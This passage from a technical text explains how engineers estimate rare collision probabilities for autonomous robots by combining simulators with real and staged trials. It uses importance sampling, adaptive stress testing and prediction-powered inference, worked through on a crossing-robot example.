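Such retraining can improve how a simulator models a rare situation but distort how often the situation arises. Suppose the robot's engineers stage 100 crossings with a reversing van and add them to the log of 100,000 ordinary crossings. A simulator that faithfully reproduced the combined data would show a reversing van in about one crossing in 1,000, 500 times too often. The engineers would still have to set the frequency of reversing vans from traffic records.

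## Using real trials to check and correct simulated estimates

Traffic records cannot show how often a robot's own brakes respond late, or what happens when they do. Engineers need trials to find out, and because real trials are slow, they have to choose carefully which ones to run. They can repeat simulated failures on the real system, use the simulator to choose the conditions for real trials, or run real and simulated trials in pairs and use the differences to correct a simulated average. In each case, they can replace the real system with a second simulator that they trust more than the first.

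### Repeating a simulated failure in a better simulator

A detailed driving simulator can be too slow for the thousands of rollouts that adaptive stress testing needs. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched a cheap simulator first and used the failures they found to guide a search in the detailed one. They borrowed the backward algorithm, which other researchers had developed to learn a difficult video game from a single demonstration. It works as follows:

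1. Find a failure in the cheap simulator and replay its disturbances in the detailed one, which gives a path there that may or may not end in failure.
2. Train an adversary that starts ten steps before the end of this path.
3. When a batch of rollouts contains a failure, move the starting point four steps earlier and continue training. If the adversary reaches a limit on training without causing one, move the starting point back anyway.
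4. After five such moves in a row without a failure, discard the path as a fault of the cheap simulator.

The adversary only has to learn a few new steps at a time, because it has already learned how to cause a failure from the later steps. Its actions also vary at random, so it can find a similar failure when the original does not carry over exactly.

Koren and colleagues tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The table shows how many steps of the detailed simulator each search needed to find a collision. In the last column, the adversary kept the network trained in the less detailed simulator.

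| What the cheap simulator simplified | Direct search | Backward algorithm | Backward algorithm, network kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter to smooth the car's sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No lidar-based perception system | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

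The searches in the simpler simulator took another 25,600 to 112,000 steps, so the method saves time only if those steps run much faster. In DriveSim, a commercial simulator from Nvidia, the backward algorithm found a collision in 4,060 steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, the 44,800 steps of a direct search would take more than four days.

These results are some years old, and the tested car was easy to make fail because it ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Keeping the trained network was also less reliable than the table suggests. In several of Koren and colleagues' cases, the search found no failures with the kept network but succeeded from a fresh start. All the reported case studies ended in a collision, so they do not show how well the five-move rule separates false failures from real ones.

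The rule should work for the flaw in the crossing robot's simulator that makes an approaching car jump several metres closer. A simulator in which cars move continuously would replay the path without the jump, and the adversary would probably find no collision near that path.

Replaying failures can remove false alarms, but it cannot reveal a failure that the first simulator never produced. Koren and colleagues warn against using their method to estimate a total failure probability. The method steers the search in the detailed simulator towards failures that exist in the first simulator, so the estimate could miss others and be much too low.

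### Letting the simulator choose the trials

Importance sampling can use a simulator to choose the trials without relying on it for their outcomes. Peherstorfer, Cui and colleagues (2016) called this multifidelity importance sampling. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) sets out the procedure:

1. Draw many sets of conditions and run them in the cheap model.
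2. Fit a proposal, such as a mixture of normal distributions, to the conditions under which the cheap model fails.
3. Draw a smaller number of conditions from the proposal and run each of them in the reference environment.
4. Weight each failure there by p(x)/q(x), and average over all the trials.

The estimator has the same form as before,

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1_F(x_i) p(x_i)/q(x_i),

but now 1_F(x) is the outcome in the reference environment and p(x) is the real probability of the conditions x. The cheap model affects only q(x), which cancels when testers take the average. The estimate is therefore correct on average even if the cheap model is poor, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever a real failure can occur. Peherstorfer and colleagues proved this without assuming anything about the cheap model's accuracy. On their test problems, which used computer models as the reference, the method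 was up to several orders of magnitude faster than importance sampling with the expensive model alone.

A poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not shift its average. Suppose the crossing robot's engineers can trigger each of the three faults of route A on a closed road. If all three matter in the simulator, the engineers trigger each one in half the crossings. Route A then causes a collision in 12.5% of crossings, and each collision gets a weight of (0.02/0.5)³ = 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The average is 8 × 10⁻⁶, the true probability of route A, and 700 crossings give a relative error of 10%.

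Now suppose that, in the simulator, the approaching driver's behaviour wrongly has no effect on collisions. The engineers therefore trigger only the camera and brake faults and leave the driver's fault at its natural rate of 0.02. Only 0.5% of crossings end in a collision, each with a weight of (0.02/0.5)² = 0.0016. The average is again 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the simulator's mistake has not biased the estimate, but reaching a 10% error now takes about 19,900 crossings, 28 times as many as before.

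The engineers have to compute the weights with the real fault rate of 0.02, which comes from the logs. If they used the simulator's rate of 0.015 instead, 700 real crossings would give an estimate of about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, the same wrong answer as simulation alone.

*Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) treats the choice of surrogate as a trade-off, because a more accurate surrogate takes more computation to run but reduces the number of resource-intensive trials. In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) instead save trials by using the same ones to train the surrogate and to build the proposal distribution.

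### Failures that the proposal leaves out

*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) states that the proposal q(x) must cover everything that can happen under the original distribution. This condition is easy to meet in theory with a defensive mixture, which includes a share of ordinary trials.

Such a mixture helps more when the missing failures are common. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a learned map of the dangerous starting conditions for a small drone missed some of the failures. The researchers drew 15% of their runs from the map and 85% from the ordinary distribution. With a million runs, they obtained an upper bound of 1.38% on a failure probability of about 1.37%, compared with 1.43% from a standard method without importance sampling. The map's errors reduced the benefit of using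 it but did not invalidate the bound. The ordinary runs could make up for the failures the map missed because the drone failed in more than 1% of those runs.

The reversing van on route B is far too rare for this. If 10% of 700 trials were ordinary crossings on a public road, a van would cause a collision in about one study in 7,000. That collision would have a weight of 10 and raise the estimate to about 0.014, or 1,400 times the true probability. In every other study, the van would add nothing to the estimate. The engineers will run only one study, so they can't rely on the estimate being correct on average over all possible studies.

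### Learning where a policy fails

Testers can also train a model to predict failure directly from the starting conditions, without simulating what happens next. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to estimate the probability that a policy fails from given starting conditions. The final policy failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in the policy's training, when it failed more often, and assumed that those failures resembled the final policy's.

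If the outcome still depends partly on chance once x is fixed, the proposal with the lowest variance is

q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x).

Because of the square root, starting conditions that lead to failure 1% of the time get a tenth, rather than a hundredth, of the extra sampling given to conditions that always do. Testers can draw from this proposal by generating ordinary starting conditions and accepting each with probability √f(x). This takes little time because they run the policy only on the conditions they accept.

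Uesato and colleagues tested a car on racetracks and a humanoid that had to stay standing, both in simulation. The humanoid fell about once in 110,000 rollouts, but with the predictor they typically found a fall after 33. Estimating the probability of a fall to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 rollouts instead of 510,000. The predictor reduced the rollouts needed by a factor of 34 for estimation and about 3,100 for finding a single fall. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to include every weakness, while a search can use the same one each time. For the car, estimation took 750 rollouts instead of 11,000.

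They checked these estimates against up to 20 million plain rollouts in the same simulators, so the results are good evidence for the method in simulation but not evidence about real robots. They also warn that if the predicted risk is too low for some dangerous conditions, a study of limited size will often underestimate the overall failure rate. They suggest running plain sampling as well and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation, but it doesn't help when failures are too rare for plain sampling to find.

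He and colleagues' 2026 study of a four-legged robot also used a learned risk score to choose the test conditions. Their "criticality world model" predicts only how dangerous the current situation is, not what will happen next. For the walking robot, they trained it on the outcomes of earlier rollouts, labelling the last four steps before a failure as dangerous. The score isn't a calibrated probability, but it doesn't need to be one because the physics simulator MuJoCo determined each outcome. Errors in the score therefore did not bias the estimate of about 3.6 failures in 10,000 runs, although differences between MuJoCo and real ground still could.

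He and colleagues then used the score to choose situations for further training, which reduced the estimated failure rate to 2.4 in 10,000. They used the same model to decide when the newly trained policy should take over from the original one. Letting it take over at a lower risk score, with no further training, reduced the rate to 1.5 in 10,000. Because they also used the model to choose the terrain for the final test, failures in situations it scored as safe would have been rare in both the training and the test. The estimate is still correct on average, but if the test happened to miss such failures, the new policy could look better than it is.

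They also ran 50 weighted trials on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. The original policy had an estimated failure rate of 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. This interval is narrower than 50 ordinary trials would have given at the same failure rate (roughly nine percentage points either way), even though the effective sample size was only 12.4. The effective sample size depends on the weights of all the trials, but the estimate uses only the weights of the failed ones, and the most heavily weighted trials had presumably succeeded. If one of them had failed, the estimate would have been much higher, and the reported interval does not fully allow for failures like this that the sample happened to miss.

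### Replacing only the doubtful outcomes

Li and Xiu's hybrid method keeps most of the surrogate model's pass-or-fail predictions. Testers accept a prediction if the predicted margin ĝ is more than a threshold γ from zero, and otherwise run the original system to find the true margin g.

A verdict that they accept can be wrong only if the model's error exceeds γ. By Chebyshev's inequality,

P(|g − ĝ| > γ) ≤ (root-mean-square error)²/γ².

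Setting the right-hand side to 5 × 10⁻⁶ gives a γ of about 447 times the root-mean-square error, the impractically large safety margin calculated earlier for the crossing robot. Testers can avoid choosing γ in advance. They rank all the samples by how close the predicted margin is to zero, rerun the closest batch in the original system, update the failure count, and repeat with the next closest batch until the count settles.

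Under this stopping rule, testers can stop before they find every case the simulator misclassified, because the failure count may level off first. If a fifth of the robot's real collisions looked clearly safe in the simulator, the engineers would never rerun them and the estimate would stay a fifth too low. Multifidelity importance sampling avoids this bias because every outcome it counts comes from the reference environment. The hybrid method needs fewer runs in the reference environment when the low-fidelity model is reliable away from the failure boundary, but a learned simulator that makes cars vanish in a crash isn't reliable there.

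### Correcting a simulated average with paired trials

Testers can also start with the simulated failure rate and measure how far it is from the real one. Let Y be 1 if the real robot fails under certain conditions and 0 otherwise, and let f be the simulator's result for the same conditions. Then

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f].

Simulation can supply the first term on the right cheaply. The second is the model error with its sign reversed, and testers can estimate it by running n trials both in reality and in simulation. With N further simulated runs, this gives

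p̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x_j) + (1/n) Σ [Y_i − f(x_i)].

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is correct on average for any simulator, because the second term removes whatever bias the first contains. Its variance is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With enough simulated runs, the first part becomes negligible. The method then improves on real trials alone if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y), which requires the simulator to predict individual outcomes well.

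Suppose a robot fails 30% of the time, so that Var(Y) = 0.21. If the simulator agrees with reality in 90% of pairs, and misses real failures as often as it predicts false ones, Var(Y − f) is 0.10, and the testers need about half as many real trials. If it agrees in only 75% of pairs, the variance is 0.25, and they would do better to ignore the simulator.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to robot arms in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They recreated each real scene in a conventional physics simulator, matching the objects and their starting positions, and ran the same policy in the real and simulated scenes. Their confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials and do not assume a normal distribution. They tested a policy trained for a single task and π0, a general-purpose policy fine-tuned on several tasks.

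Adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for a similar interval by 20% to 25%. This modest reduction matters because robot researchers often run only 20 to 40 real trials per policy, and each one takes time to set up. Badithela and colleagues also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. To limit the loss in such cases, they offer a version that also uses an interval computed from the real trials alone.

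The guarantee holds only for the distribution from which the testers draw their scenes. It does not depend on the kind of simulator, so a learned simulator could replace the physics engine. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a small number of paired real trials to calibrate simulated results, for delicate tasks such as putting a peg in a hole.

### Why pairing does not help with very rare failures

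The probability that the crossing robot has no real collision in 10,000 paired crossings is e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90. The matching simulated crossings are even less likely to contain a collision. The correction is therefore exactly zero in nearly nine out of ten studies, and the estimate stays at the simulator's 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.

In the other studies, the correction is far too large. A single real collision adds 1/10,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the true value. If a simulated crossing ends in a collision but no real one does, which happens in about 3% of studies, the estimate becomes negative. These errors average out over many studies, but an engineer who runs only one can still get a badly wrong estimate.

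A valid upper bound better shows how little the pairs reveal about the real failure probability. That probability can't exceed p_θ plus the probability that the real robot collides when its simulated counterpart does not. If 10,000 pairs contain no such case, the rule of three bounds the second probability at 3 × 10⁻⁴. The total is about 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is thirty times the robot's true collision probability and almost the same as the bound from 10,000 real crossings without a simulator.

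Pairing may make the estimate less precise. If each pair shares only its starting conditions, and the faults arise by chance during the crossing, a real and a simulated collision will almost never occur in the same pair. Var(Y − f) is then the sum of the two separate variances, a third more than the variance of the real outcome alone. If the simulator also gave false alarms, showing a collision in one of every 10,000 safe crossings, the variance would be more than ten times that of real trials alone.

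### Staging the crossing robot's faults

The engineers can get much more information from trials in which they cause the faults deliberately. They split the probability of route A into two factors:

P(collision by route A) = P(all three faults) × P(collision | all three faults).

The first factor comes from the log of 100,000 crossings, which gives each fault's rate to within about 2.2%. If the faults are independent, the log also gives the product of the three rates to within 3.8%.

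Staged trials supply the second factor. The engineers run 700 crossings on a closed road, and before each one they toss a coin for each fault to decide whether to trigger it. About 88 crossings have all three faults, and all of these end in a collision. Multiplying the fraction of crossings that end in a collision by the weight 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ gives about 8 × 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of 10% from the trials. Including the uncertainty in the fault rates, the total error is √(0.10² + 0.038²) ≈ 11%. Plain sampling on public roads would need about ten million crossings to reach the same error.

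Most of that 11% comes from the coin tosses. The engineers could instead assign the same number of crossings to each of the eight combinations of faults. The number of three-fault crossings would then not vary by chance, and the error would fall to little more than the 3.8% from the fault rates.

The engineers can also repeat each staged crossing in the learned simulator with the same faults. If all 700 outcomes agree, the simulator is probably right about what happens when the faults coincide, and its error on route A must come mainly from how often the faults occur. They can correct that from the log by raising each fault rate from 0.015 to 0.02.

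Multiplying the rates assumes that the faults are independent, which can only be partly checked against the log. The log would show a strong link between two faults, as in the earlier example of low sun blinding both the camera and the driver. But each pair should coincide only about 40 times, give or take 6, so a 10% excess would go unnoticed.

If the three faults are fully independent, the log should contain all three together only 0.8 times on average. But faults can be independent in pairs and still occur as a triple more often than the product of their rates. If triples were three times as common, the log would still contain two or fewer 57% of the time, compared with 95% under full independence. The engineers could not use such a log to tell the two cases apart, although route A would be three times as dangerous in one of them. More staged crossings would not help, because the engineers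 decide how often the faults coincide in them.

The 700 crossings also leave some uncertainty about collisions with fewer faults. About 260 of them have exactly two faults, and the log adds another 118. If none of these roughly 380 crossings ends in a collision, and all pairs of faults are equally dangerous, the rule of three bounds the collision probability with two faults at about 0.8%. Crossings with exactly two faults make up 0.12% of all crossings, so they could contribute as much as 9 × 10⁻⁶ to the robot's risk, more than route A does. Reducing this maximum contribution to a tenth of route A's probability would take about 4,400 two-fault crossings without a collision. The engineers could learn more from each trial by also measuring how close the car came to the robot.

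### What testers can and cannot stage

The robot's own faults are the easiest to stage. Engineers can delete a car from the camera's output or delay the brake command by a chosen amount. A remote-controlled soft dummy car can stand in for a driver who fails to slow down. But these substitutes have to resemble the real faults. A real camera failure may hide a car in only some frames, and the robot might respond differently to that than to a car that is missing from every frame.

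Natural conditions such as low sun, rain or ice are harder to create, but testers can often wait for them and then run staged crossings. They can do little to reproduce people's reactions to real danger. A driver who knows about a test will pay more attention than one on the way home, and no responsible tester would put an unsuspecting pedestrian in the robot's path. In their robot-arm experiment, He and colleagues limited the disturbances and kept people away, so the trials were safer but could not show how the robot behaves around people.

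The engineers could easily stage a reversing van if they thought of it. In this example, the robot would hit the van every time, so a few dozen trials would reveal a serious fault to repair. But the engineers would find no reason to try this in the log or the simulator. Without such trials, their 95% interval for route A runs from about 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.7 × 10⁻⁶, just below the robot's total collision probability of 10⁻⁵.

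Even after staging the van, the engineers would not know how often it appears. They can conclude from the log that its frequency is at most 3 × 10⁻⁵. Because every staged crossing with a van ends in a collision, the same upper bound applies to the probability of route B. To lower that bound, they would have to observe more traffic or repair the fault.
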